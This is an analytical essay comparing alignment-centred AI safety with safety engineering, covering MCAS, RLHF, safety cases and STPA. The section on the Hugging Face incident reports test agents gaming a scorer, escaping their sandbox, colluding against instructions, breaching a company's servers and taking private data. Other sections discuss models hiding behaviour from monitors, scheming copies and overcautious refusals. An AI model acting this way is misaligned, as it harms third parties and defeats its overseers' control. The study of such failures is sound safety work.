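"Aligned" is an awkward word for MCAS, which followed a fixed rule and had no goals. If the word means trying to do what the designers want, it applies to MCAS about as well as it does to a thermostat. If it means behaving as intended, the answer depends on which intention is meant. Boeing programmed MCAS to lower the nose when an angle-of-attack reading was high, but wanted the nose lowered when the angle itself was high. MCAS was aligned with its instructions and still helped to kill 346 people, as one would expect from Khlaaf's argument. It was misaligned with what Boeing wanted, and Amodei and colleagues could have listed it beside their cleaning robot that switches off its own vision. This broad sense of "misaligned" covers the accident, but foreseeing it would still have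 required a hazard analysis.

The case also somewhat weakens the critics' argument. Boeing carried out a hazard analysis and the FAA certified the aircraft, so safety engineering was in place and did not prevent the crashes. Design was also not the only factor. *Lion Air Flight 610* (Molloy, 2019) reports that Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. But safety engineering did leave a written set of assumptions about pilots, which investigators could compare with the flight recorders to identify the wrong ones.

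### "Safe AI" and "safe use of AI"

Unlike MCAS, which had one job on one type of aircraft, a general-purpose language model has no single job, and Khlaaf thinks it makes little sense to call one safe. She wants developers and auditors to borrow a concept from self-driving cars, the "operational design domain", which describes the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. A car that is safe on a motorway in clear weather may be dangerous in a city or in snow. She argues that someone has to assess each intended use of a general-purpose model separately. In one of her worked examples, developers train a skin-cancer classifier on images that under-represent some groups of patients, and someone then uses it on a person whose skin is not white. She puts the hazard, a missed cancer, in the second most severe of four severity categories and the second most frequent of five frequency categories.

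Khlaaf and Myers West write that the Israeli military has used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations when identifying targets in Gaza, although such models are known to perform poorly in Arabic. A mistranslation that would inconvenience a tourist could get someone killed there, and a model's average score doesn't measure how much harm its errors would cause in a particular use.

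Khlaaf accepts that people use a general-purpose model for more purposes than anyone could list, and says this has made the risk of such models intractable to evaluate. She takes it as a reason to assess particular uses and stop making claims about the model in general. This is reasonable for a hospital or an army, which knows what it wants the model for. It is less useful to a company that releases an assistant to the public, and some of the harms the company worries about, such as help with a biological weapon, come from uses it never intended.

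Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe a choice between "safe AI" and "safe use of AI", a contrast they credit to Winther and Fredriksen. Developers who want safe AI try to make the model itself trustworthy, while those who want safe use treat it as a component they cannot trust and build a system around it that catches its mistakes. In a self-driving car, AI may recognise objects on the road while ordinary software, which engineers can check line by line, guards against dangerous commands. Bloomfield and Rushby observe that developers rely more on the model's own good behaviour as AI takes over more of a system, which they think is backwards. Training can suppress many of a language model's bad outputs, but it will always miss some, because there are huge numbers of individually rare defects.

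Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their approach becomes difficult when an AI agent does general office work. It is hard to say what a correct result is, let alone write a program to check for one, so the checker will probably be another AI model. It may then fail on the same inputs as the model it is checking, which is the shared-sensor problem again. Bloomfield and Rushby ask for checkers that differ from the systems they monitor and are demonstrably more reliable, but they do not say how to demonstrate this. They also waver on the value of alignment. They call internal tuning "welcome and necessary" but insufficient, then end by urging developers to stop trying to align models in pursuit of safe AI. The first position is easier to defend, because an external check has less to catch if the model misbehaves less often.

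The charge that AI companies do only alignment is wrong as of 2026. OpenAI combines alignment with other safeguards. According to *Can we make AI alignment framing less wrong*, a post comparing the companies' published approaches, Google DeepMind also tries to improve the model's behaviour while assuming that it will still need thresholds for dangerous capabilities and monitoring around the model. Alignment researchers have also taken up the engineers' worry that a single cause could make several safeguards fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* starts from the premise that every safety technique may fail under some conditions, and examines whether different techniques fail together. But these safeguards mostly cover the model and the company's own computers, and a hospital cannot tell from them whether the model is safe enough for its patients.

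### The limits of human feedback

Safe use also depends on how much a developer can expect from the alignment layer, and *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) argues that this is far less than companies imply. Its co-author Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology has written about applying system safety to AI. The paper examines the common aim of making a model "helpful, honest and harmless" and finds that the people in charge of the training are reluctant to define these words. In one influential project, the researchers mostly let the workers who compared answers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

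In one variant of RLHF, an AI model acts as the judge and picks the less harmful of two answers. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues object that this tolerates harm as long as the alternative is worse. The comparison ranks the answers but sets no threshold for acceptable risk. If both answers would help someone poison a reservoir, the judge still picks one. An engineer who picked the safer of two aircraft designs would still have to show that it met the FAA's limit.

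Feedback can also reward the wrong quality, because people and reward models tend to rate answers that agree with the user more highly, sometimes above correct ones. A model trained to please may also give out a recipe for napalm if the user invents an innocent reason for wanting it. Training in the opposite direction may make the model refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which only means stopping a program.

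Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues trace the underlying problem to what Nancy Leveson calls the "curse of flexibility". Software lacks the physical constraints that limit what designers of machines can attempt, so people build systems too complicated for anyone to specify or check properly. They want the field to stop building and relying on large general-purpose models, and to make smaller ones for limited purposes, with requirements that engineers could write down. This would remove the difficulty of assessing a model with no defined use, but the companies would have to give up the product they sell.

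Their paper argues from other people's research, with no experiment of its own, and it is more convincing when it argues that RLHF is insufficient than when it argues that RLHF is useless. It concludes that such training does not increase system safety, but grants earlier that the training partly succeeds in making a model's outputs more predictable, safe and controllable. It also calls value alignment impossible by technical means alone, because people hold different values and keep renegotiating them. That is a serious objection to aligning a model with "human values", but a weaker one to training a model to follow rules that a developer has written down. Developers can set such rules and measure how often a model breaks them, as some of the papers in the 2026 survey do with targets for refusals, though somebody must still decide how many failures are too many.

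### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West think the wrong people are deciding. They extend Khlaaf's complaint about one word to a whole vocabulary. AI developers, they argue, replace the terms and methods of safety engineering with vaguer ones, which makes it easier to adopt AI quickly, above all in the military. They call this "safety revisionism". One of their examples is "red-teaming". In cybersecurity, a red team stages a realistic attack to test whether an organisation can detect it and respond. AI developers use the word for probing a model until it produces something harmful, and then adjusting the model. Khlaaf and Myers West say engineers already call this boundary or stress testing, and that it proves little unless the testers know where people will use the model. They make a similar complaint about "safety case", as does *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a critique that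 draws on safety science.

Words usually change meaning between fields without harm, but here the danger is that somebody relies on the old meaning. An officer who manages risk in a weapons programme knows what a safety case has to prove under military standards. If a vendor offers one that proves much less, the officer may approve a system with what Khlaaf and Myers West call "a veneer of safety". They name no official whom the vocabulary has misled, so this remains only a plausible risk.

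Khlaaf and Myers West have a stronger complaint about thresholds. In Chauncey Starr's scheme, technologists measure a risk and society's representatives decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies now do both. In their frameworks, companies promise, for example, that a model will not cause a "large-scale catastrophe", but they don't define a catastrophe or give an acceptable probability of one. The thresholds they publish typically describe what a model can do, such as help build a weapon, and which safeguards the company will then add. A company could respect all of these capability thresholds without estimating how likely or how severe the harm is, which is what an engineer's risk threshold concerns.

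AI differs less from other industries in this respect than critics suggest. The public did not vote on aviation's one-in-a-billion limit, and makers of medical devices set their own criteria for acceptable risk. But Boeing could not choose the FAA's limits. The stronger complaint is that an AI company often sets the threshold, tests its own model against it and decides what to do about the result. An outside authority with the power to overrule the company would be a large improvement, and fixing the problem would not require a public vote on every number.

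Khlaaf and Myers West also blame the new vocabulary for making safety easy to dismiss. In February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" but by building things such as reliable power plants. Khlaaf and Myers West point out the irony that safety engineering is a large part of what makes power plants reliable. In their view, Vance could dismiss safety because talk of alignment and speculative dangers had detached the word from its practical meaning. They may be right, but one speech is weak evidence. Politicians who dislike regulation complained about safety rules long before anyone worried about AI, and Vance might have said the same thing even if the companies had used the word as engineers do.

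### Meaning and motive

All these critics make two claims. The first is that AI developers use "safety" to mean something narrower than, or different from, what engineers mean. Anyone can check this against published definitions. It is largely true of work that treats a model's good behaviour as proof of safety, less true of the companies' recent descriptions of layered safeguards, and hardly true of researchers who define alignment by the harm it prevents.

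Critics also claim that the companies benefit from the confusion and encourage it. Khlaaf's 2023 paper says only that the confusion has "allowed" developers to abdicate safety. By 2025 she and Myers West wrote of "co-option", though they acknowledged that developers might be weakening safety principles "purposely or inadvertently". Others more clearly imply intent. The notes to *The Co-opting of Safety*, an episode of the podcast muckrAIkers, say that technology companies have "co-opted and weaponized" the concept, and call the alignment tax a myth. In June 2026, *Computer Says Kill*, from the podcast Computer Says Maybe, presented Khlaaf's view that the industry is working to redefine and shrink her field.

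The evidence for this second claim is mostly circumstantial. Companies that want to sell AI to armies and governments benefit from a safety standard they can meet. Khlaaf and Myers West add that the industry lobbies heavily, keeps much of its work secret and describes scrutiny before deployment as too burdensome. This gives the companies a reason to prefer a loose definition, but it doesn't show that they chose the definition for that reason. The history suggests they didn't, because Bostrom and others had tied safety to a machine's goals before Anthropic or OpenAI existed, and they weren't selling chatbots. The companies could still have kept this meaning because it was convenient.

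People who worry about superintelligence also say that the companies' safety work conceals a neglected problem, but they disagree with Khlaaf and Myers West about what that problem is. Shapira's *The Facade of AI Safety Will Crumble* calls the work an inadequate facade because it studies the behaviour of today's models and ignores the danger of much more capable ones. Khlaaf and Myers West regard that danger as speculative, and say that AI developers use it, along with talk of an arms race, to discard established limits on risk.

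The 737 MAX inquiry shows what better evidence could look like. The JATR panel spent two weeks reviewing certification documents and related data held by Boeing. It noted reports of "undue pressures" on Boeing engineers who were checking the aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Khlaaf and Myers West offer no comparable evidence from inside an AI company, such as a record of managers choosing a weaker definition of safety because a stronger one would have delayed a release.

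## The case for putting alignment at the centre of AI safety

Alignment researchers have a serious reason to start with the model. Engineers in older industries mostly guard against worn parts, operator mistakes and incorrect requirements, none of which involves an attempt to get around the safeguards. A capable AI model might try to get around them if that helped it pursue its aims. The hazard would then lie partly in those aims, and a safeguard designed for passive parts might only delay the model.

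### A part that works against its safeguards

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's version of this argument, separates mistakes from misalignment. In its example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. A misaligned system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for instance by giving a wrong answer that the people checking it will accept. Shah and colleagues think that testing and other standard engineering practices can greatly reduce mistakes because no adversary is involved, whereas in misalignment, they write, the AI is the adversary.

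Besides deliberate plotting, their definition of "adversary" covers a bias that training has made instinctive and a model that has come to believe sincerely that some harmful action is good.

Independent protections are less effective against an adversary than against random failures. The switch and valve on the chemical tank each failed once in 1,000 demands, so together they failed once in a million. Suppose an agent instead faces two software barriers, and one attempt in 1,000 gets past each. If the agent had to pass both in a single attempt, it would need about a million attempts on average. If it can work on the first barrier until it succeeds, keep what it has learned and then start on the second, it needs about 2,000. The demands on the barriers are no longer random, even though the barriers may still have nothing in common. *AVIATE presentation* (2024), a set of slides on safety engineering,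 lists randomness and independence among the assumptions of traditional methods, and raises the question of whether they hold for software and people.

Adding a monitor may also change a model's behaviour, whereas adding an alarm doesn't change a valve. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid training a model on a monitor's alerts, since the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of stopping it.

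The NRC's decision to leave sabotage out of its numerical safety goals gives this distinction some support. Its engineers could estimate how often a pump would fail, but had no comparable estimate for sabotage.

### Why safety engineering may be a weak analogy

In Redwood Research's *Fields that I reference when thinking about AI takeover prevention*, AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris writes that safety engineering probably has the most methodical approach of any field to arguing that a system is very unlikely to fail unacceptably. But he thinks his colleagues rely too much on comparing AI to safety engineering, and he disagrees with those who consider it the most relevant analogy.

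One of Shlegeris's reasons is that AI deployments are structured differently from aircraft. An aircraft has many parts, and accidents tend to come from unexpected interactions among them, so the engineers' main task is to manage complexity. An AI deployment has far fewer parts, but people understand them far less because a neural network learns its own structure. He mentions that a string of near-gibberish can make a model misbehave. A careful study of how the model connects to other software would not have predicted this.

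His other reason is that safety engineering mostly doesn't deal with adversarial failures, which are a large part of his concern. Relatedly, he compares AI models with dishonest employees. It is very unlikely that 90% of a large company's staff are spies, so a randomly chosen colleague can usefully check a suspicious piece of work. But if one copy of a model is scheming, the other copies may well be scheming too. A second copy would then be like the tank's second protection when it depended on the same sensor as the first.

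The adversarial point is the better of the two. The point about structure is true of the model but less true of the reviewers, monitoring software, permissions and other servers around it, all of which people designed. Some of the worst failures may come from how these parts fit together.

The case for alignment also becomes stronger as models become more capable. Shah and colleagues expect supervision to get harder as the gap between the system and its overseer widens. Jan Leike, who now leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because models were not yet really superhuman. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist at Redwood Research, expected many methods to start failing once models were far more capable than people. If a model can outthink whoever builds its barriers, its developers have to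 depend more on what it tries to do.

But alignment training depends on supervision as well. If people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, they cannot reliably reward the good one. Greater capability is therefore a better reason to do more alignment research than to rely on the result. Shah and colleagues themselves plan for failure, with a second line of defence that treats the model as an untrusted insider.

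Other researchers are less worried. Adrià Garriga-Alonso told Transformer that he had left his AI safety job because he expected current methods to be enough. One reason he gave was that models learn to understand human values from their training text. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Any regulator in the older industries would still consider that an enormous risk.

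### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, both sides of the dispute got a real case to argue over. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could hack. An agent passes by exploiting a software flaw to obtain hidden text called a flag. OpenAI ran the test without the filters that block hacking in its public products, to see the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal server that was connected to the internet.

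According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found previously unknown flaws in the package software. They used the server to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another, although they were supposed to work separately. On 10 July, one agent found Hugging Face login credentials exposed online. By the next day, agents were running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, and they later obtained a limited amount of private data. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this.

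The agents were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI (2026) first said that they were looking for the solutions. But Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, studied the agents' transcripts at OpenAI's offices and found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. The agents had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and believed that the scorer would reject any flag they hadn't obtained in the intended way. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve that way, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how to fool the scorer. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

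Nobody told the agents to do this, which is the important fact for anyone who puts alignment first. Epoch AI, a research group, stressed that the model chose to commit what would be a serious crime for a person, just to cheat on a benchmark. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. Nearly all of those active on the message board at the height of the attack joined in anyway, much as Shlegeris's worry about copies would suggest. One agent hesitated over running unauthorised code on a real company's system, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO". OpenAI traced the behaviour to agents cheating for reward, persisting with seemingly impossible tasks, communicating without authorisation and adopting other agents' goals. It also found that training had reinforced some of the cheating.

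However, the agents were not quite like the schemers in Shlegeris's argument. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to the automatic scorer. Some copies also refused to take part, and a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

The engineers can point to how poorly OpenAI had contained the test. The sandboxes depended on a server with an internet connection. OpenAI was already monitoring many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not these tests. It later concluded that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. In late May, one team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who dealt with a package server outage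 in early July did not know what those signs meant. Tests resumed after the first repairs, and by 8 July the agents were back on the internet.

In an interview publicised by the AI Now Institute, Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, said that basic engineering practices "could have perfectly prevented this incident". She thinks that talk of a model's intent lets the company escape responsibility while making its product look unstoppable. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told The National (2026) that if a chemical company's product ate through its container and spilled into the neighbourhood, people would demand accountability rather than marvel at the chemical. Jason Keirstead, a security executive, told The Stack that the agents had no need for the package server.

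"Perfectly" is too strong. OpenAI had tested the sandbox, and the agents got out by combining flaws that OpenAI did not know about. Still, cutting the server's connection would have closed the route they took, and working monitors would probably have shortened the attack. Chaudhry is right about accountability, but a corrosive chemical differs from these agents because it eats through steel at a rate that a chemist can look up, and it does not search for another exit after someone mends the tank. Khlaaf may also be right that words such as "knew" and "chose" credit the model with too much. An engineer would still have to predict what such a system does when it meets a barrier, and these agents did not give up when they met one.

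OpenAI responded with stricter isolation and more alignment training, and paused some of its training runs in the meantime. Isolation works well for tests, since an agent being tested can do without most of the internet. It is a much less complete solution for an assistant that has to read its user's email and buy things online, because the assistant needs that access to be useful. The incident supports the case for alignment most strongly for assistants of this kind. Even for them, the instructions and software around the model matter. In later tests, OpenAI found that the standard ChatGPT instructions and software could make attacks on infrastructure more than a hundred times rarer.

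### The engineers' reply

Safety engineers already knew from conventional software that copies of a system can fail together. Software does not wear out, so its failures are systematic, meaning that every copy has the same flaw, which appears whenever the right conditions occur. Every 737 MAX with the original MCAS, for example, had the same weakness. *Applying Systems Thinking to System Safety Requirements* attributes most software-related accidents to flawed requirements, which every copy of a program shares.

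Leveson's method of hazard analysis also covers accidents in which nothing breaks. In the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, for example, every part may have worked as designed. Such losses are becoming more common and more important, according to *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Shlegeris's remark about unexpected interactions describes this work fairly well, and the work is relevant to AI too, because a model interacts with people and other software.

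Roel Dobbe gives this work far more weight than Shlegeris does. In *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), he argues that AI researchers confuse a reliable model with a safe system. A government can use an accurate face-recognition program to persecute people. A weather model that is sometimes wrong can be safe enough for aviation, because pilots get new measurements and know how to react to a sudden change. Dobbe concludes that engineers can design safety only into a whole system, and calls safe general-purpose AI an oxymoron. His examples show that good model behaviour is not always necessary or sufficient for safety. They do not show that it is unimportant in an agent with wide access, and the weather model is reassuring largely because it cannot act on its own forecasts.

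A month before the incident, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applied system-level methods to an imaginary AI company whose coding agents can change the company's own software. In one scenario, the order to shut down an agent arrives too late because the warning was delayed or lost on its way to the person in charge, which is close to what happened to the warnings at OpenAI. In another, staff gradually allow more exceptions and remove alerts that never seem to catch anything, until every safeguard has become weaker in the same direction. Both failures can happen without a scheming model, and a test of the model alone would not reveal them.

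The reply is weaker on adversaries. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that the method behind the second scenario assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that adapted its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) use Leveson's approach to argue that an AI system can operate exactly as its developers trained it and still create a hazard. But they do not try to address alignment, and they leave open whether their framework would work for AI as broadly able as a person. The engineers have a good answer to the charge that they only understand broken parts, but so far only a partial answer to the charge that they do not account for systems that actively work against them.

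### Defining the field by harm

Harding and Kirk-Giannini offer a definition of AI safety that favours neither side. Under their Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if, and only if, it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They compare this with two narrower definitions. The Catastrophic Conception limits the field, entirely or mainly, to catastrophic harms from future systems. The Engineering Conception treats the field as a branch of safety engineering, so research counts only to the extent that it uses engineers' methods.

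They first ask which definition best explains why the field's typical projects belong together. Defining the field by future catastrophe arbitrarily excludes much ordinary technical work, which consists of experiments on existing models. It also separates problems with a common origin, such as hate speech and bomb-making instructions, which a model produces because both were in the text it learned from. The engineering definition excludes proposals for licensing powerful models and theoretical work on whether intelligent agents would have reasons to seek power. That theoretical work makes up much of the original argument for worrying about alignment.

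Harding and Kirk-Giannini's second question is which definition of AI safety would reduce harm the most. They imagine a research community that chooses projects and consults experts solely by how much harm it expects them to prevent. A second community considers only future catastrophes, and a third considers only engineering. Either restriction can make a community overlook something useful. They also fear that companies could exploit either one. A developer could talk about distant catastrophes while resisting regulation, or do respectable engineering while neglecting autonomous agents, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini think have no analogue in traditional safety engineering.

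This second argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, because a community that correctly ranked projects by the harm they prevent would of course prevent the most harm. Real communities have to guess, and nobody can say with much confidence how much a given piece of research lowers the chance of a catastrophe. Specialists who talk mainly to one another may make faster progress than a broad field whose members cannot judge each other's work. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophic harms would not turn out to have more merit than other work, while Shlegeris would presumably rank it first. Both sides could accept the definition and still disagree about what to fund.

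Harding and Kirk-Giannini deny that their definition is trivially broad. It excludes work on whether those who use AI hold power legitimately, on justice for people whom AI has already harmed, and on how AI can help people flourish. But Khlaaf and Shlegeris both fall well within it.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use their definition to argue that AI companies should stop separating "ethics" teams from "safety" teams, that researchers on social and catastrophic harms should publish in the same places, and that funders should consider projects that make no claim about catastrophe. Under their definition, alignment belongs at the centre of AI safety only if it prevents more harm than the alternatives. Someone could attempt that comparison for the Hugging Face incident, because OpenAI has evidence of what its existing monitors would have caught, but there is no such evidence yet for a model capable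 enough to evade those monitors.

The Safety Conception is less useful to somebody deciding whether to release a product. It sorts research projects by their aims, while an engineer wants to know what a particular system could do to the people around it. A company could organise its research exactly as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend and still release a model without having identified any hazards in its use.

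## Whether safety cases and hazard analysis can be applied to AI models

A company could borrow hazard analysis from older industries to find out what harm its AI model could do, and the safety case to argue that it has dealt with the danger. Both methods work reasonably well when the model has one job in a known setting. They are much harder to apply to a general assistant, because its developer cannot list everything people will use it for.

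### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with the claim that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Engineers break this claim into smaller ones until each is narrow enough to support with evidence such as test results. They also have to explain why the evidence supports the claims. They often draw the whole argument as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, with the main claim at the top and the evidence at the bottom.

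Suppose that a hospital wants a language model to draft discharge letters on its adult surgical wards, and that a doctor will check every letter. The main claim is that this arrangement is acceptably safe on those wards. One hazard is a letter that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, and the case might make three smaller claims about it:

- The model rarely gets a dose wrong. In a test on past records from the same wards, one letter in 500 contained a wrong dose.
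- A simple program catches most of these errors by comparing each letter with the patient's prescription record. It missed one in 100 of the errors that testers inserted.
- Doctors notice many of the errors that remain. In a trial, they found most of the wrong doses that researchers had hidden in ordinary letters.

If the model and the program fail independently, a wrong dose reaches the doctor in one letter in 50,000. The argument has to justify this assumption of independence. The model may have copied the dose from an outdated prescription record, in which case the program will find that the letter and the record agree and miss the error. A reviewer can spot this gap in the argument, whereas the test results alone would look reassuring. The case also would not cover the children's ward, where doses depend on body weight.

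The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965 in response to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Offshore oil and the railways followed after other disasters, and most recently high-rise housing did, after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. Under this approach, the regulator sets goals, and the company argues that it has met them in whatever way suits its system. The approach is attractive for AI because AI changes faster than anyone can write detailed rules.

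### How AI researchers adopted safety cases

In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed safety cases for advanced AI, as did Marie Davidsen Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI. Both groups pointed to the method's use in older industries. Clymer's group focused on catastrophes, which it defined as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. A developer might argue that its model cannot cause a catastrophe, that controls around the model would prevent one, or that the model would not cause one even if it could.

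The simplest of these is an inability argument. Developers work out what an attacker would need from the model and test the model on similar tasks. If it fails, they conclude that it would add little danger wherever people used it.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, made safety cases part of its research agenda in 2024. Its researchers have since helped to draft an argument that a model is unable to carry out cyberattacks and to sketch a safety case based on controls. By 2025, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had included safety cases in their published safety frameworks.

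Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York describe this history in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. They think AI researchers have taken the idea of the safety case and left out much of the method. Their main complaint is that AI researchers typically make their case at release, when they test the finished model, fail to find dangerous behaviour, and argue that the model is safe to deploy. In the older practice, engineers begin the case when they begin the design and maintain it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout its development, and successful test flights are only part of the evidence. For an AI model, such decisions would include what to leave out of the training data and whether to build a model whose reasoning people cannot read.

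Feakins, Habli and Morgan also find mistakes in the arguments themselves. In one template, the claim that an AI system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack rests directly on test results, with no argument for why those results support it. The hospital would make the same mistake if it reported its figure of one in 500 without explaining why past records resemble future patients. They also question the restriction to catastrophes, asking whether a model's having learned the wrong goal becomes a hazard only once the damage reaches billions of dollars.

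Their criticism is fair to Clymer and colleagues, who said they were focusing on deployment decisions. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who briefly discuss the whole life of a system, and to a 2025 paper from the AI Security Institute, which mentions steps during development, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan acknowledge. AI developers also have a good reason to rely on tests of the finished model. An engineer can learn a great deal about how an aircraft will fly from its design documents, but a developer can learn much less about how a neural network will behave from a record of its training.

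### The alternatives from York

Feakins, Habli and Morgan want the safety case to be based on engineers' usual process of finding hazards, reducing them and accepting the remaining risk, with a log of what the developers did about each hazard.

One of their examples is a model that could help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The model learns the relevant facts from its training data, which is too large for developers to clean completely. RLHF makes the model more likely to refuse dangerous requests, but it still doesn't refuse reliably, so the developers add deliberative alignment, which trains a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. RLHF can also make the model more likely to flatter users, and the person responsible may decide to accept that side effect.

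They then draw the argument as a diagram. The top claim is that a frontier AI system (one of the most capable) does not lead to a catastrophe. Below it are two hazards: help with weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. For each hazard, the developers must make separate claims about development, deployment and the period after release, and attach evidence to each claim.

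This improves on a case made only of test results, because a reviewer can see what the developers did at each stage. But it is still a sketch and does not settle how much risk is acceptable. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would seem infinite. They answer with the British principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further precautions would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But if the severity were infinite, any reduction in the probability would justify any cost, so the company could never stop adding precautions.

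Habli's earlier paper with Hawkins and others handles the setting better. The paper divides a safety case into four linked arguments, and the "BIG" in its title stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The first argument covers the trade-offs between safety and other ethical concerns, such as privacy and fairness. The second covers the whole system in which people use the model. The third covers models trained for one purpose, and the fourth covers general-purpose models. In the discharge-letter example, the model's developer would supply the argument about the general-purpose model, and the hospital would supply the one about the wards, the doctors and the checking program.

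The links between arguments matter because a finding in one can change another. Habli and colleagues give the example of an AI system that recommends treatment for sepsis. Doctors know that a drug that raises blood pressure is dangerous for a patient whose blood pressure is already high, so the developers penalise the model during training for recommending it. They also argue that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm on its own, since even detailed advice about a biological weapon becomes dangerous only when it reaches somebody with the motive and materials to use it. Their scheme works well for a hospital, which can describe its own wards, but a company that releases an assistant to the public has no comparable setting to describe.

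### Greenblatt's objection

In a 2025 post, Ryan Greenblatt objected to safety cases for AI altogether. He argued that they have bad "epistemic effects", meaning that they make people reason worse, and that companies should publish reports on the risks instead. A company that has to argue that its AI is safe has a strong incentive to look for evidence that supports that conclusion.

Engineers call this problem "paper safety". Feakins, Habli and Morgan reply that it comes from doing safety cases badly. In a proper safety case, they say, developers gather evidence about risk throughout development, which is close to what Greenblatt asks for. They suspect he is really criticising the version that AI researchers have made.

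Their reply is only partly convincing, because engineers have produced paper safety too. Habli and colleagues cite a warning from the official review into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 that safety cases could become a bureaucratic exercise. By then, Britain had been using them for four decades. Habli and colleagues also concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work as regulation, and that industries adopt them mainly because they seem sensible. This weakens any argument that AI companies should use safety cases because older industries do, whichever version they choose.

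As a remedy, Clymer and colleagues had suggested that reviewers also read a "risk case", an argument that the system is dangerous. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that their inventors meant them to replace safety cases. Neither fact shows that an opposing argument would be useless to a reviewer. Greenblatt's reports would also leave the conflict of interest in place if each company wrote about its own models and nobody outside the company could reject its reports.

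### Leveson's method applied to AI

Habli and colleagues cite Nancy Leveson among the critics of safety cases. Her own method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), is a way of finding hazards, and its results can be used in a safety case or without one. Analysts begin by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls what, with commands running down and information coming back up. They check each command in the diagram and look for possible causes of any that could be unsafe.

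Carlucci and colleagues applied hazard analysis to an imaginary AI company. Their diagram shows an oversight team, a software engineer and a coding agent, all acting on the company's code. One hazard is that the safeguards do not match what the model can do. Using a related method, which looks at how ordinary work varies, they found that this mismatch might arise overnight if the company installs a more capable model while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.

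The same method identified two problems with human review of the agent's work. First, the agent submits an explanation with its code, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code matches it instead of judging the code independently. Being careful does not fully prevent this. Second, the agent's code and tests accumulate in the company's software. After some months, reviewers are partly comparing the agent's new work with its old work, so any consistent bias looks normal.

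Carlucci and colleagues also examined what AI companies and legislators have published about who is responsible for what. They found four tasks with no named owner, including assessing catastrophic risk and deciding to pause or restrict a model. The documents assigned the authority to widen a model's deployment but not the authority to narrow it. The companies may well have people with these responsibilities and not mention them in what they publish.

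These findings are possible faults that have not been confirmed. The analysts worked from public documents, used language models to propose many of the scenarios, and lacked the data to rank the hazards by likelihood or severity. But testing the model alone would not have produced this list, and a company could check some of the findings by asking who is responsible for the relevant task.

STPA gives firmer results when the agent's job is narrower. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) applies it to an agent that resolves calendar clashes. The agent can list events, change them and send emails. In the paper's example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the same time as a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason in an email to a colleague.

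Doshi and colleagues start from this loss and derive a requirement that emails leave out private details, which they turn into a rule that ordinary software can enforce: nothing private from an event may go to someone who is not attending it, unless the user agrees. The software would inspect every action before it happens, so the rule would apply whatever the model had written. To test this, they modelled the system in a formal language and had a program check every possible sequence of actions up to a certain length. The program quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings.

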